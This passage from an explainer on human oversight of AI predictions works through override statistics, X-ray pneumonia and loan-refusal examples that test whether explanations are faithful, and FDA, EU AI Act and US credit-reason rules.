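An organisation can tell whether review helps by checking only its overrides, because accepting a prediction leaves the model's decision unchanged. In a yes-or-no decision, review raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. Here 20 of 65 were right, or 31 per cent. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide to Europe's AI law, counts an unrecorded override as a failure of oversight.

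A small log is weak evidence of how often overrides are right. If overrides were right half the time on average, about one or two in 1,000 logs of 65 overrides would have 20 or fewer right. Four out of 13 is the same proportion, but about 13 per cent of logs of 13 overrides would have a result that low.

The overrides don't show how many errors the reviewers missed, so the hospital can draw 200 of the 935 accepted predictions at random and have specialists settle the right answer for each. They would find about 17 errors, which implies about 80 among all the accepted predictions. The reviewers therefore caught about 20 errors out of 100. The first judgements in the log also show how often a reviewer started with the right answer and then switched to the model's wrong one, which is a direct measure of overreliance.

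The hardest part is establishing which answers were right. A patient sent home after an override may seem to have been healthy only because he went to another hospital when he got worse. The specialists should therefore use later tests, and they shouldn't know which answer came from the model. The problem is worse for a lender, which eventually learns whether a customer repays if a loan officer overrules a refusal, but never learns this if she overrules an approval. A log that counts only known outcomes would therefore measure only her overrides of refusals. The lender could fill part of the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, if it can bear the losses and the loans wouldn't harm the applicants.

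### A highlighted patch on an X-ray

Suppose the pneumonia model analyses an X-ray of a 58-year-old man with a cough. The radiologist reads the image first and writes "probably clear, faint shadow at the base of the right lung". The model predicts pneumonia with a probability of 0.7, and the heatmap highlights the shadow. The X-ray is his, he is within the age range of the test patients, and according to the hospital's records, half of such predictions are right.

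She turns off the overlay, looks again at the shadow the heatmap highlighted, and sees that it is real. She opens an X-ray from last year and sees the same shadow, which suggests an old scar. She also checks the area behind the heart, where pneumonia is easy to miss, and finds nothing.

An engineer blurs the shadow on a copy of the image, and the probability falls to 0.3. Blurring an equally large patch of the other lung leaves it at 0.68. The heatmap seems faithful, since the model did rely on the shadow. But a shadow that hasn't changed in a year is poor evidence of a new infection, so the prediction should be given little weight.

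This doesn't show that the man is healthy. He has a cough, and early pneumonia may not be visible on an X-ray. If he is breathing normally and has no fever, the radiologist might suggest another X-ray in two days. If he is seriously ill, a CT scan is the better choice because it can show pneumonia that doesn't appear on an X-ray.

### A refused loan

A loan officer can't check a prediction of default by looking at the applicant, because any default would happen later. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, and a model puts an applicant's risk at 22 per cent. The listed reasons are a missed credit card payment, large debts and only eight months in her current job.

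A risk of 22 per cent is accurate if about 22 of every 100 similar applicants would default, so one applicant's outcome can't show that it was wrong. The lender may not know its error rate at this risk level, because it has refused most applicants at that level and never saw whether they would have repaid. The officer should also check whether the model's developers tested it on people like this applicant. If they tested it only on employees and she is self-employed, its accuracy for employees is weak evidence of its accuracy for her.

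The officer can check the reasons, however. She asks for the original credit file and finds that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without that entry, the model's output falls to 14 per cent, below the limit. The refusal therefore depended on an error in the data that no study of the model's general accuracy would have revealed.

She also reruns the model on the original application with three years in the current job instead of eight months. The risk falls only from 22 to 21 per cent. Changing the time in the job together with each of the other reasons, in case one masks another, makes almost no difference either. The applicant's short time in the job had little to do with the refusal, although the attribution method listed it as a main reason. If the missed payment had been real, the lender could still have refused the loan, but it shouldn't have told the applicant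 that her job was the reason.

### When nobody can check in time

Sometimes a decision can't wait for an independent check. The organisation should decide beforehand what its staff will do in that case, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't easily work it out.

One option is to treat the output like a laboratory test with a known error rate. Suppose a patient is getting worse quickly, and half of the model's "pneumonia" predictions are right for patients like him. If the benefit of treating a real pneumonia immediately is four times the harm of giving unnecessary antibiotics, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of pneumonia is above 0.2. Here it is 0.5, so the doctor can start antibiotics and check the diagnosis later. A convincing heatmap shouldn't make her more confident than the model's record for similar patients justifies, because highlights often failed to help people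 catch wrong predictions in the experiments described earlier.

This option needs a record from similar patients. Without one, the hospital can restrict what the model does. It might let the model move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue but not send anyone home. An error then makes other patients wait somewhat longer, and a radiologist still reads every image.

Deferring the decision is often better when waiting does little harm. A lender can usually take another day to get the right credit file, and a hospital can keep a patient under observation overnight. But an applicant may lose a house while the lender checks, so waiting isn't always safe.

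### American rules on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a device. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets four conditions in a statute, and a program has to meet all of them:

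- It isn't intended to analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces and gene sequences.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published studies.
- It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

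The X-ray model fails the first condition, so it remains a device however good its heatmaps are. Independent review matters for programs that work from ordinary records. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions. The rules do apply if the program predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

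The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA now treats time pressure as a possible obstacle to independent review but hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. A doctor with two minutes to decide may be unable to review the program's reasons, even if it displays all of them.

According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends that the program or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information would help a doctor decide whether her patient resembles the test cases. But the statutory condition concerns what a program is intended to let her do, and doesn't require evidence that the displayed reasons are faithful to the model or that doctors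 who review them catch its errors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in its online edition of the Act, says the instructions for such a system must give the accuracy found in testing and the known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specify the input data. A reviewer needs these facts to judge whether the model's record applies to the case in front of her.

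The same article requires information that helps users interpret and explain the output, where applicable. It mentions testing and validation for accuracy but not for explanations. A provider could therefore supply a heatmap without showing that it reflects what the model used.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. They don't generally have to verify an output before acting on it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule doesn't require them to check the explanation for the match, and EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

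In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The reviewers who lowered accuracy to 87.5 per cent could have had all the abilities Article 14 lists.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

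A refused applicant might also use the European Commission's *Article 86*. It lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, but not a radiology model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

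The amended dates leave it unclear whether applicants already have this right. Article 86 is in a chapter that the 2026 regulation did not postpone, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems might also exclude many models now in use. An essay from AlgoSoc argues that the right may have little practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

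Article 86 doesn't require anyone to test whether the stated elements affected the output. The lender in the example might give a clear and meaningful explanation that cites the applicant's short time in her job, without finding out that this barely affected the output.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies even if a complex algorithm prevents the lender from identifying the reasons accurately.

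In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders can't simply rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the reasons they choose don't accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. For example, a lender might choose "insufficient income" when the model's decision was actually based on a missed payment.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted, still require specific reasons. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* notes that many of the documents withdrawn that month interpreted the same two laws, so a lender should check the status of the 2023 circular before citing it.

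Even the withdrawn guidance, which emphasised accurate reasons, gave no procedure for testing them. A lender that lists the three features with the highest attribution scores in its letter may believe it has complied. Rerunning the model with each of those features changed, separately and together, would give it better evidence that they are why it refused the loan.
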